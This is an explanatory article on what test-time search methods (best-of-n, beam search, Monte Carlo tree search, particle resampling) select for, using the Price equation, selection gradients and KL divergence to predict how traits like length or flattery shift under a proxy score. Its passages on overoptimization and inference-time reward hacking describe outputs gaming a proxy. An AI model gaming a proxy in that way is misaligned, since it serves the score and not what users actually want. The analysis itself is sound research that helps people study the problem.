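# What best-of-n sampling, beam search and tree search actually select for

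## What do these search methods do to a model's outputs?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Because it chooses each token partly by chance, it can answer the same question in many ways. Developers use this variation by having the model write several answers, or several beginnings of answers, then scoring them and keeping the ones that score best. Best-of-n sampling, beam search, Monte Carlo tree search and particle resampling are four ways of doing this. Researchers count them as forms of test-time scaling because they use extra computation while the model is answering rather than while it is learning. All four leave the model unchanged and affect only which of its possible outputs reach the user.

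Answers that score well may also run longer, take more steps or agree more readily with the user. Each such measurable property of an output is a trait, and the question is which traits change, and by how much, when people select on the score alone. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and piebald coats. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) retells the case and shows that traits outside the reward can rise in the same way when reinforcement learning trains a language model. It explains the rise with the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average to how closely the trait is associated with reproductive success. Its experiments concern training, which changes the model itself.

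### A distribution over answers

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and from the tokens already written, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

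Sampling draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. If the correct answers to a question have a total probability of 0.3, about three in ten sampled answers will be correct.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of possible answers as a tree. The prompt is the root, every partial answer is a node, and every complete answer is a leaf. Each sampled answer is a walk from root to leaf. Sampling settings such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, change the odds of each walk, so they count as part of the base model, which is the model that generates candidates before any selection.

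### What the score measures

People who use these methods usually want answers with a quality that takes a lot of work to check, such as being factually right or being what a careful human would prefer. This quality is the true objective. The methods instead select by a proxy score, a number that a computer can easily calculate for every candidate. OpenAI draws this distinction in a note on the mathematics of best-of-n and warns against optimizing the proxy too hard. Past some point, the proxy score may keep rising while the true objective stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

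Some proxies are ordinary programs. A verifier for code can run the tests, and a verifier for arithmetic can compare the final number with a known result. Where no program will do, developers train a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then fits the scores r so that

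probability that annotators prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. As Liu and colleagues note, the comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a reward of 4.2 can't be interpreted on its own.

An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer is right and gives the whole solution one score. A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps and can score a solution step by step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two by having each choose among 500 sampled solutions, and the PRM did significantly better. But a PRM is also a learned model, and *VeriGate* (2026) lists bias and poor calibration among its faults.

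Judging the beginning of a solution is also a different task from judging a complete one, because every line so far may be correct and the approach may still not lead to a correct answer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) makes this objection to using typical reward models on incomplete answers. A search that commits to one beginning and finishes it once needs the continuation value, which is the average quality of the answers the model would write from that beginning. Some PRMs estimate roughly this. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues trained theirs by having the model finish solutions many times from each step and recording how often they were correct.

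Selection replaces the base model's distribution p with a new one, q, over the answers that users actually receive. KL divergence measures how far apart the two lie:

KL(q ‖ p) = sum over all answers y of q(y) × log( q(y) / p(y) )

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when selection changes nothing, and it grows as q concentrates on answers that were rare under p. OpenAI gives a simple case in which a rule draws answers until one falls inside a chosen set, then returns that one. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's probability, so a rule that accepts only the top quarter of answers by score has a divergence of log 4, or about 1.39 nats, from the base model. KL divergence measures only how much selection changes the distribution, so accepting the longest quarter of answers gives the same 1.39 nats as accepting the most accurate quarter.

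### The four procedures

Best-of-n is the simplest.

1. Draw n complete answers independently from the base model.
2. Compute the proxy score of each.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

In best-of-n sampling, the candidates don't influence one another until all are complete. For mathematics, Snell and colleagues use a weighted variant that adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

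Beam search compares answers while they are still incomplete and keeps the K highest-scoring ones, where K is the beam width. In the older version, the score is the probability the model assigns to the partial answer.

1. List the possible first tokens and keep the K most probable.
2. List the possible next tokens after each partial answer kept.
3. Score every extended partial answer by adding up the log-probabilities of all its tokens.
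4. Keep the K highest and drop the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are complete, then return the highest-scoring one.

This version is deterministic, and its score reflects usefulness only as far as the model's probabilities do. The newer version works in whole reasoning steps, usually one line each, and scores them with a verifier instead of those probabilities. Snell and colleagues ran it as follows.

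1. Sample N first steps from the base model.
2. Score each with a PRM.
3. Keep the N/M highest-scoring partial answers.
4. Sample M continuations of each survivor, which brings the number back to N.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solutions end or 40 rounds have passed, then choose among the N results by weighted best-of-n.

(They give the name "beam width" to M, the number of continuations per survivor. Here width always means the number of survivors.)

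Monte Carlo tree search comes from programs that play board games. It builds a tree of partial answers and records how many times it has visited each branch and the average score of the answers that passed through that branch.

1. Select. Starting from the prompt, move down the tree, taking at each node the branch with the largest value of Q + c × √(log n / m). Q is the branch's average score, n the number of visits to the node, m the number of visits to the branch, and c a constant. Branches with no visits come first.
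2. Expand. On reaching the edge of the tree, have the model propose one or more next steps and add them as new nodes.
3. Roll out. Let the model complete an answer from a new node, and score it.
4. Back up. Update the averages and visit counts of every branch on the way back to the prompt.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the best answer found or follow the most-visited branches.

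The square root is large for branches with few visits, so the rule directs some of the search to less-explored parts of the tree. Implementations vary, and many of the systems surveyed in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) train a value model to score unfinished answers. Snell and colleagues tested a simpler related method called lookahead search, which changes how beam search scores each step. The model first writes up to k further steps at temperature zero, and the PRM then scores the end of that preview.

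Particle resampling, also known as particle filtering or sequential Monte Carlo, is similar to verifier-guided beam search, but it chooses which partial solutions to keep at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be kept. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj et al., 2025) applies it to mathematics problems.

1. Sample a first step for each of N partial answers, the particles.
2. Score each particle with a PRM and convert the scores into weights.
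3. Draw N particles with replacement, each with a chance proportional to its weight. Strong particles tend to appear several times, and weak ones may vanish.
4. Sample one further step for each particle drawn, independently of the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all the answers are complete.

Beam search treats the scores as exact, whereas random resampling gives lower-scoring partial outputs, or particles, some chance of continuing. Resampling also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while best-of-n and beam search use only the ranking, so changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect what those two methods select. After repeated resampling, most particles can be copies of a few ancestors, a loss of diversity that *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) aims to reduce.

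### Variation, selection and descent

In all four procedures, the base model generates varied candidates and the score determines which ones are kept. In the step-wise methods, each partial answer that is kept becomes the start of several new ones, which share its text but vary in how they continue it.

For particle resampling the likeness to evolution is exact. Probability theorists worked on such algorithms long before anyone applied them to language models, and Del Moral, Hu and Wu (2011), in *On the concentration properties of Interacting particle processes*, describe them in the vocabulary of genetics, with individuals, a fitness function, a selection stage, a mutation stage, parents and ancestral lines. If G is the fitness, one round of proportional selection changes the share of each variant, on average, to

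new share = old share × G / (average G in the population)

The ratio of G to its average is the variant's relative fitness. It averages one across the population, and a value of two means twice as many copies as random choice would give. *Coalescent tree based functional representations for some Feynman-Kac particle models* (Del Moral, Patras and Rubenthaler, 2019) covers the case in which each individual is an entire path. Selection picks a path according to its fitness, and mutation lengthens it by one random move. In particle resampling of text, the path is a partial answer and the random move is a next step sampled from the base model. If two finished solutions with the same first three lines descend from one particle, they are relatives in the theory's sense.

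The other methods fit the comparison with evolution less closely. Best-of-n has only one generation, because the winning output goes to the user and no new candidates are produced from it. Beam search has generations and lineages, but it drops every candidate below a cutoff, which is more like a breeder culling animals than some animals having more offspring than others. Tree search never permanently removes a branch, because the bonus for a neglected branch grows until the search returns to it.

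Heredity is stricter here than in organisms. Extending an answer only adds text at the end, so an opening choice persists in every descendant. None of the four procedures combines parts of two candidates, as sexual reproduction combines genes from two parents. Some other methods do. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Mind Evolution, in which a model recombines and refines its own earlier candidates.

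The largest difference between search and reinforcement learning, which Wei and colleagues also contrast, is that search doesn't change the model. In reinforcement learning, rewards change the model's weights and so affect all its later answers. Search uses rewards to guide the work on a single problem, and the same base model then handles the next prompt.

### One problem, four answers

The table below shows four solutions a model might write to the problem 25 × 12 − 40, whose answer is 260. Two columns give invented PRM scores, one after the solution's first line and one for the complete solution.

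| Solution | Working | First line | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 × 12 = 300; 300 − 40 = 260 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 12 = 10 + 2; 250 + 50 = 300; 300 − 40 = 260 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| C | 12 − 40 = −28; 25 × (−28) = −700 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| D | 25 = 20 + 5; 240 + 60 = 310; 310 − 40 = 270 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Best-of-4 uses only the last column and returns B. Within this group, B has a relative fitness of four and the others have zero.

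A beam of width two starts from the same four first lines. It keeps B and D, each with a relative fitness of two, and drops A and C, even though A's first line was sound and the solution needed only one more line to finish. The model then writes two continuations of B and two of D. Suppose that in each pair one continuation correctly gets 300 and the other wrongly gets 310, and that the PRM scores the correct ones higher. The beam keeps the two correct ones, the model writes two continuations of each, and all four final solutions reach 260. Solution D lost under best-of-4 because of an error in its second line, but here the model had another chance to write that line.

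Particle resampling with weights proportional to the first-line scores would have given A a better chance of surviving. A's relative fitness is 0.70 divided by the average score of 0.6125, or about 1.14, so A would average that many copies among the four. It would have about a 26 per cent chance of disappearing in the first round.

Half of the original solutions were correct, and all the solutions that survive best-of-4 or the beam are correct, as intended. Selection also had two unintended effects. The share of solutions that split the multiplication into two easier ones rose from half to all, and the average length rose from two and a half lines to three. The PRM may score visible working more highly, or splitting a multiplication may actually prevent mistakes, but the shift in the output is the same in both cases. A different set of four draws could have moved these traits the other way,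 so we need to calculate the average shift over many runs.

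## How does the Price equation tell which traits will rise?

The average shift in a trait depends on how closely the trait varies with an answer's chance of being selected. George Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, worked this out for genes but presented it as part of a mathematical treatment of selection in general. In one non-genetic example, students' chances of passing a course vary with their IQ, and the course leaves IQ unchanged. The covariance between IQ and the relative chance of passing then gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who start and those who finish. Best-of-n is like this course because it selects among answers without editing them.

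### From shares to a covariance

Price published a more general version in 1972, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Number the possible answers to a prompt, and for answer i write

- pᵢ for its share of the candidates before selection,
- qᵢ for the share of the selected population that descends from it,
- wᵢ = qᵢ / pᵢ for its relative fitness,
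- zᵢ for its value of some trait, such as length,
- zᵢ′ for the average value of that trait among its descendants, and Δzᵢ for the difference zᵢ′ − zᵢ.

The change in the trait's mean is the mean after selection minus the mean before:

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢzᵢ′ − Σ pᵢzᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢzᵢ splits this into a part due to changed shares and a part due to changed trait values:

Δz̄ = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ + Σ qᵢ(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

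Since qᵢ = pᵢwᵢ, this is the same as

Δz̄ = Σ pᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σ pᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The sum on the left is the average of w × z minus the average of z. Relative fitness averages one, so we can also write it as E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the definition of a covariance. The sum on the right is the average of w × Δz. The result is the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance is the selection term, and the average of w × Δz is the transmission term. Frank stresses that q counts descendants by their ancestor's type, not their own. If a three-line draft grows into a five-line answer, that answer is still a descendant of the three-line type, and the two extra lines count toward Δz.

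Price and Frank don't discuss best-of-n, but their definitions cover it. The winning answer reaches the user exactly as the model wrote it, so Δz is zero for every answer and every trait, and the transmission term disappears. For best-of-n, then,

mean after selection − mean before = Cov(w, z)

This holds for any measurable trait of an answer, such as length, correctness, flattery or the number of commas. It also holds for any other selection rule that returns a candidate unchanged. Beam search and particle resampling extend the partial answers they keep, so the transmission term must be included again.

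A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the shift is also

correlation of w and z × standard deviation of w × standard deviation of z

The spread of w reflects how hard the rule selects, which for best-of-n depends on n. The spread of z comes from the base model. If every answer a model writes opens with an apology, selecting among its answers can't remove the apology, whatever the scorer rewards.

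The covariance in the Price equation can be used even when a trait's relation to fitness is curved. Covariance is usually thought of as a measure of straight-line association, but the derivation didn't assume a straight line. Price pictured a line fitted to a scatter plot of fitness against the trait. The line may fit the individual points badly and still give the change in the population mean exactly.

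### Four ranked answers

Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt, and a reward model ranks them. The quality column gives the true objective.

| Rank by proxy score | Quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 | 200 |
| 4 (best) | 0.25 | 400 |

To estimate what best-of-2 would return on average, one could draw pairs of answers again and again. OpenAI uses a more efficient method, which considers every possible subset of the pool at once. In a pool of m answers, the answer of rank k wins a subset of size n only if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. There are C(k − 1, n − 1) such subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The probability that rank k wins is therefore

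C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n)

For n = 2 and m = 4, the four answers, ranked from lowest to highest score, are selected with probability 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The mean quality of the selected answer is the sum of each answer's quality times its probability, and the mean length is calculated the same way.

| n | Mean quality | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 250 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 317 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 350 |
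| 4 | 0.25 | 400 |

The Price equation should give the same numbers. Under random choice each answer would win a quarter of the time, so relative fitness is four times the probability of winning, or 0, 2/3, 4/3 and 2 for n = 2. The covariance with length is the average of (w − 1) × (length − 250):

(150 − 16.7 − 16.7 + 150) / 4 = 66.7

Adding this shift to the starting mean of 250 gives 317, as in the table. The divisor in the covariance has to be four because the covariance describes the whole pool. Many statistics programs divide by one less than the number of observations, because they estimate the covariance of a larger population from a sample. Here that would give a shift of 89 tokens. Frank makes the same distinction between a population and a sample in answer to critics who say that Price's covariance isn't really a covariance.

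At n = 2 the covariance with quality is also positive, at 0.10. Measured in standard deviations of each trait in the pool, quality rises by 0.28 and length by 0.60, so even where selection works as intended, it moves length about twice as far as quality. The covariance with quality is zero at n = 3 and −0.19 at n = 4. The answers and their scores stay the same, but a larger n puts more of the fitness on the top-ranked answer, which in this pool is long and poor.

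### Total and direct selection

The covariance gives the total shift in length but not the reason for it. The scorer may reward length itself or something that long answers tend to have.

Animal breeders met this problem before Price did. Alan Robertson's 1966 paper *A mathematical model of the culling process in dairy cattle* considers farmers who cull some of their cows after each lactation. Milk yield is one reason for keeping a cow, but nobody knew much about the others. Breeders usually predict genetic gain by multiplying a trait's heritability by its selection differential, which is the difference in the trait between the selected parents and the whole herd. Robertson showed that this isn't justified when the causes of culling are unknown. If the daughters of different bulls survive at different rates, the genetic gain in a trait can instead be estimated by the covariance between the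 relative survival of each bull's daughters and their average for that trait.

In modern notation, Robertson's theorem states that the response to selection is Cov(w, g), where g is the part of the trait that parents pass on. Best-of-n passes on the whole answer, so g equals the full trait value z, heritability is one, and the response equals the selection differential. The covariance gives the right total even if we don't know why a reward model scores some answers higher, just as it does when we don't know why farmers chose particular parents.

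An example with two traits that tend to occur together helps separate the reasons. Half of a base model's answers end with a check of the result, and half are long. Of the answers with a check, 80 per cent are long, compared with 20 per cent of those without. One scorer gives a point for a check and nothing for length, and breaks ties at random. A second scorer also ranks answers with a check above those without, but breaks ties in favour of the shorter answer. The table gives relative fitness under best-of-2.

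| Type of answer | Share in base model | Fitness, ties at random | Fitness, ties to the shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, short | 10% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Check, long | 40% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| No check, short | 40% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| No check, long | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

When ties are broken at random, best-of-2 returns an answer with a check unless both draws lack one, so the share with a check rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The share of long answers also rises, from 50 to 65 per cent, although length has no effect on the score. This is a correlated response, which occurs because most long answers contain a check. A long answer without a check is no more likely to be selected than a short one without a check.

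Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, introduced the standard way of detecting this. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, credits their paper with starting a "cottage industry" of field studies. The method fits relative fitness by least squares to all the measured traits together. With two traits,

w = 1 + β₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + β₂(z₂ − z̄₂) + error

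The coefficients β are the selection gradients. Each one gives the difference in fitness that goes with a difference in one trait when the other stays fixed. Least squares leaves an error that is uncorrelated with either trait, so taking the covariance of both sides with z₁ gives trait 1's selection differential, S₁:

S₁ = β₁Var(z₁) + β₂Cov(z₁, z₂)

The first product is direct selection on trait 1, and the second is what trait 1 gains or loses through its association with trait 2. The same step for every trait gives S = Pβ, where P is the matrix of the traits' variances and covariances. Multiplying by the inverse of P recovers the gradients:

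β = P⁻¹S

In the example, each trait is scored 1 when present and 0 when absent. Both variances are then 0.25, and the covariance is 0.15. With random ties, the differentials are 0.25 for a check and 0.15 for length. The formula gives a gradient of 1 for a check and 0 for length, so length rises only indirectly.

When ties go to the shorter answer, the share of long answers still rises, from 50 to 57 per cent. The gradients are now 1.3 for a check and −0.5 for length. For length, the indirect gain is 1.3 × 0.15 = 0.195 and the direct loss is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so the net rise is 0.07. A developer who saw only that answers had grown longer might conclude that the scorer favours long answers, when it actually penalizes them.

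The gradients depend on which traits the researcher has measured. If someone records length but not checks, the regression gives length a gradient of 0.6 when ties are broken at random, which looks like a direct reward for length. When ties go to the shorter answer, it gives 0.28, which has the wrong sign. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) describe the same trade-off in evolutionary genetics. The covariance of a trait with fitness captures all selection on it but can't separate direct from indirect selection, while gradients can separate them only among measured traits. Even when both traits are measured, if nearly every answer with a check is long and nearly every one without is short, the data contain few cases that distinguish the two traits, and small sampling errors produce large errors in β.

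Even a well-estimated gradient is a regression coefficient, which does not necessarily measure a causal effect. Frank (2026) points out in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that such decompositions are pure algebra. They have a causal meaning only when someone interprets the coefficients as effects and specifies what stays fixed in the comparison. Biologists can rarely change one trait of an animal without changing others, but this is easier to try with a scorer because one can edit an answer and score it again.

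The product Pβ also appears far from biology. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies the Price equation to algorithms that adjust the parameters of a model and writes each update as

Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ̄ is the mean of the parameters, which Frank treats as the counterpart of traits. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, and the metric M rescales it. The bias b covers changes that the slope doesn't directly account for, such as the momentum some algorithms carry over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits and f holds the gradients. In Newton's method, a standard optimization technique, M comes from the curvature of the function being optimized.

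Best-of-n doesn't update any parameters, but the same form describes its effect on answers. M is the base model's covariance matrix P, f is the vector of gradients β, b is zero because nothing edits the winner, and ξ is the random variation in which candidates the model draws. In the example with ties going to the shorter answer, the force on length is negative, but answers still get longer because P links length to the heavily rewarded check. With a base model whose checks were no longer than its other text, the same scorer would select shorter answers.

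### Can an identity forecast anything?

The Price equation follows from definitions alone, so no observation could contradict it. Some theorists consider this a serious weakness. Frank's 2012 paper quotes the economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, which defends the equation, concedes part of the point, that once we know the traits before and after selection and who descended from whom, both sides of the equation contain the same information. The equation does not predict the next generation, in which the covariances may be different.

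Frank replies that the critics are repeating his own point from 1995, when he called the equation a mathematical tautology and said it solved no problem that other methods couldn't. He thinks an equivalence is useful if it reveals hidden relations, and that much of mathematics consists of such equivalences. He also rejects the complaint that the equation can't follow a population through time, because any method needs assumptions about fitness and inheritance to do that. Given the same assumptions, he argues, the Price equation does as well as ordinary population genetics. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, likewise values it as a general theory of selection and only secondarily as a predictor.

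Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, has since made a narrower objection, to the regression coefficients and not the total. He simulated a population in which fitness rose with the square of a trait and had no linear component. A regression with only a linear term still returned a coefficient of 0.984. The Price equation balanced exactly, and the sign of the coefficient gave the right direction of change. But the coefficient didn't describe how the trait affected fitness, and it would have been different in a population with another mix of trait values. Van Veelen treats such instability as a sign that the regression has the wrong form, and he proposes using ordinary statistical tests to choose the form.

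The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a scorer gives its highest marks to answers of 300 tokens and lower marks the further an answer is from that length. If a base model writes answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens equally often, best-of-2 raises the mean from 200 to 244. If it writes answers of 300, 400 and 500 tokens equally often, best-of-2 lowers the mean from 400 to 356. Although the scorer is the same, a straight-line gradient would suggest that it rewards length in the first case and penalizes it in the second. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price made a similar complaint about his own equation in 1973, telling the biologist W. D. Hamilton that it was less useful than he had thought because it didn't distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population.

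Splitting S into P and β only partly addresses that complaint in best-of-n. An answer's fitness depends on its rank among the base model's other answers, so β reflects both the base model and the scorer. The dispute therefore does not change the total shift, but it is a good reason to be careful when explaining that shift with gradients.

Trait changes are easier to forecast for best-of-n than for wild populations. A biologist usually learns an animal's fitness by waiting to see how many offspring it leaves, and by then the change has already happened. In best-of-n, an answer's rank and n determine its relative fitness. A developer can therefore sample answers from the base model, score them, measure their traits and calculate the shift before using best-of-n. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* notes that the Price equation cannot make predictions by itself, but that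 it can if the initial distribution is known. Anyone who can sample from a language model can estimate that distribution.

The developer has to calculate the covariance separately for each prompt, because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose an easy prompt gets answers of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 0.8 and 0.9, and a hard prompt gets answers of 500 and 600 tokens with scores of 0.2 and 0.3. Over all four answers, longer ones score lower, but choosing the better answer to each prompt raises the average length from 350 to 400. Price showed in 1972 that the covariance over a whole population is the average covariance within groups plus the covariance between group averages. If the groups are prompts and each prompt returns one answer, every group has the same average fitness, so the part between groups is zero and only the covariance within prompts remains.

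This kind of forecast needs two things that the equation doesn't supply: a covariance measured on base-model samples, with enough prompts and answers to keep sampling error small, and an assumption about how that covariance will change when conditions do. In the four-answer pool, a developer who tested only n = 2 and assumed that quality would keep rising with the score would have expected further gains at n = 3 and n = 4, but quality fell at both. With a pool of m answers per prompt, the ranking formula covers every n up to m, so the developer could have calculated the fall from the same four answers. Beyond m, the winners would be rare high-scoring answers that nobody has sampled yet, so the developer would have to assume how their traits vary with the score.

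## How strongly does best-of-n select as n grows?

The ranking formula becomes simpler when the pool is so large that it stands for everything the base model might write in reply to a prompt. Ranks then turn into percentiles. Let u be the share of base-model answers that score below a given answer, so an answer with u = 0.9 beats nine in ten. Leaving ties aside for now, a newly drawn answer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n independent draws lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The slope of uⁿ gives the density of the winner's percentile:

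density at u = n × uⁿ⁻¹

This density is 1 everywhere before selection, so n × uⁿ⁻¹ is also the relative fitness of an answer at percentile u. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives the best-of-n distribution as the base model's probability for an answer multiplied by this factor.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* that best-of-n makes the same choices with a proxy score as with the true objective if the proxy is a strictly increasing function of that objective, because only ranks matter.

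With n = 2, fitness rises linearly from 0 for the worst answer to 2 for the best. With n = 16, the best answer has a fitness of 16, while the median answer has only 0.0005.

| n | Percentile above which fitness exceeds 1 | Winner's average percentile | Standard deviation of fitness | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 66.7 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 63 | 80 | 1.13 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 83 | 94.1 | 2.69 | 1.84 |
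| 100 | 95.5 | 99.0 | 7.02 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 22.3 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 99.98 | 99.998 | 173 | 10.0 |

The winner's average percentile is n/(n + 1). This is also its win rate, the chance that it outscores one fresh answer from the base model, because the n candidates and the fresh answer are all equally likely to score highest.

The standard deviation of fitness limits how far any trait's mean can move, because the correlation in the formula for the shift can't exceed one. At n = 16, the mean can move by at most 2.69 of the trait's standard deviations. The square of the standard deviation of fitness is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the base model. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives its formula as (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

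### Measuring the selection in nats

For best-of-n, the ratio q/p in the definition of KL divergence is the relative fitness. Averaging its logarithm over the winners gives

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u among winners)

A winner's percentile lies below u with probability uⁿ, which means that the winner's value of uⁿ is itself spread evenly between 0 and 1. The logarithm of such a number averages −1. So n × log u averages −1, log u averages −1/n, and

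KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For large n, best-of-n has a divergence of almost exactly log n − 1 nats, one nat less than a rule that accepted only the top 1/n of answers. Doubling n therefore adds roughly 0.7 nats, and each extra nat requires nearly three times as many answers. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach 10 nats, so OpenAI considers it suitable only for a small amount of optimization.

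Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which many papers had used as if it were exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so once n is large enough that the model has almost certainly drawn it, further draws hardly change the result. The divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

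The formula is accurate as long as repeated outputs are unlikely. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This error is negligible for long answers because any particular one is so improbable. But in their tests of a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the formula was already well above the true value at n of about 20 for prompts with one obvious reply, such as "What is the capital of France?"

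Ties between different answers have a similar effect, and Mroueh extends the upper bound to that case. Suppose a verifier only passes or fails each answer, 30 per cent of the base model's answers pass, and best-of-n breaks ties at random. At n = 16, the winner passes 99.7 per cent of the time, and the divergence is 1.18 nats, compared with 1.84 without ties. However large n gets, the divergence stays below log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. Once nearly every winner passes, raising n further barely changes the winners' pass rate or their other traits.

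### The effect of a slightly larger n

Suppose a developer already uses best-of-n and adds one more candidate. The winner's density at n + 1 is its density at n multiplied by (n + 1)u/n. That factor averages one among the current winners, so it acts as the relative fitness in a second round of selection, and the Price equation gives

change in the mean of z from n to n + 1 = (n + 1)/n × Covₙ(u, z)

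The subscript means that the covariance is among the answers best-of-n now returns, not among all the answers the base model writes.

The density formula also works for values of n between whole numbers, which makes it possible to calculate a rate of change. Write z(u) for the average trait of answers at percentile u. The mean after selection is then the integral of z(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. Differentiating the density with respect to n gives

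n × uⁿ⁻¹ × (1/n + ln u)

Among winners ln u averages −1/n, so the bracket is ln u minus its own average, and the integral becomes a covariance:

rate of change of the mean of z with n = Covₙ(ln u, z)

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives the same derivative as an integral for the case where z is the true objective. The derivation doesn't depend on what z measures, so the identity also holds when z measures length or flattery.

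As n grows, the covariance depends on a smaller part of the base model's output. At n = 100, more than 99 per cent of winners score above the base model's 95th percentile. If longer answers score better across most of the range but not within the top 5 per cent, length will almost stop rising, whatever its correlation with the score over all answers. The covariance among winners can even have the opposite sign from the covariance in the base model, as it did for quality in the pool of four answers.

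The identity becomes easier to interpret on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of ln u among winners is exactly 1/n, so

rate of change of the mean of z with ln n = (correlation of ln u and z among winners) × (standard deviation of z among winners)

The effect of extra candidates therefore depends on the factor by which n grows. Going from 500 to 1,000 candidates can change a trait about as much as going from 8 to 16, provided the trait still varies among the winners and with their scores.

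How quickly selection changes a trait as n grows depends on how the trait varies with score percentile, as two invented examples show. Suppose average length rises linearly with percentile, from 200 tokens for the lowest-scoring answers to 400 for the highest. The mean length after selection is then 200 + 200 × n/(n + 1), which is 300 tokens for the base model, 360 at n = 4, 388 at n = 16 and 398 at n = 100. Now suppose a second trait occurs in every answer above the 99th percentile and nowhere else. The selected answer has it 4 per cent of the time at n = 4, 15 per cent at n = 16 and 63 per cent at n = 100. A developer who tested only small values of n would therefore see most of the change in length but little of the increase in the second trait.

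### Exponential tilting

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. If r is the proxy score, training aims to maximize the average of r minus KL/β, where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The distribution that does this best is the exponential tilt of the base model:

q(y) = p(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Sampling directly from this distribution is hard because, as Khalaf and colleagues explain, choosing even one token correctly would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text.

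The relative fitness of an answer under tilting is e^(βr)/Z. A small increase in β changes the logarithm of this fitness at a rate equal to r minus its current average, so the same argument as before gives

rate of change of the mean of z with β = Cov(r, z) among the tilted outputs

Under tilting, traits thus respond through their covariance with the score itself, whereas under best-of-n they respond through their covariance with the logarithm of its percentile. (Khalaf and colleagues derive a similar covariance for soft best-of-n, a randomized variant.)

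The fitness n × uⁿ⁻¹ equals n × e^((n − 1) ln u), so best-of-n is an exponential tilt with ln u in place of the score and n − 1 in place of β. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove that, for a single output with continuously varying scores, best-of-n is also an exponential tilt by the original score only if that score is a constant plus a multiple of ln u.

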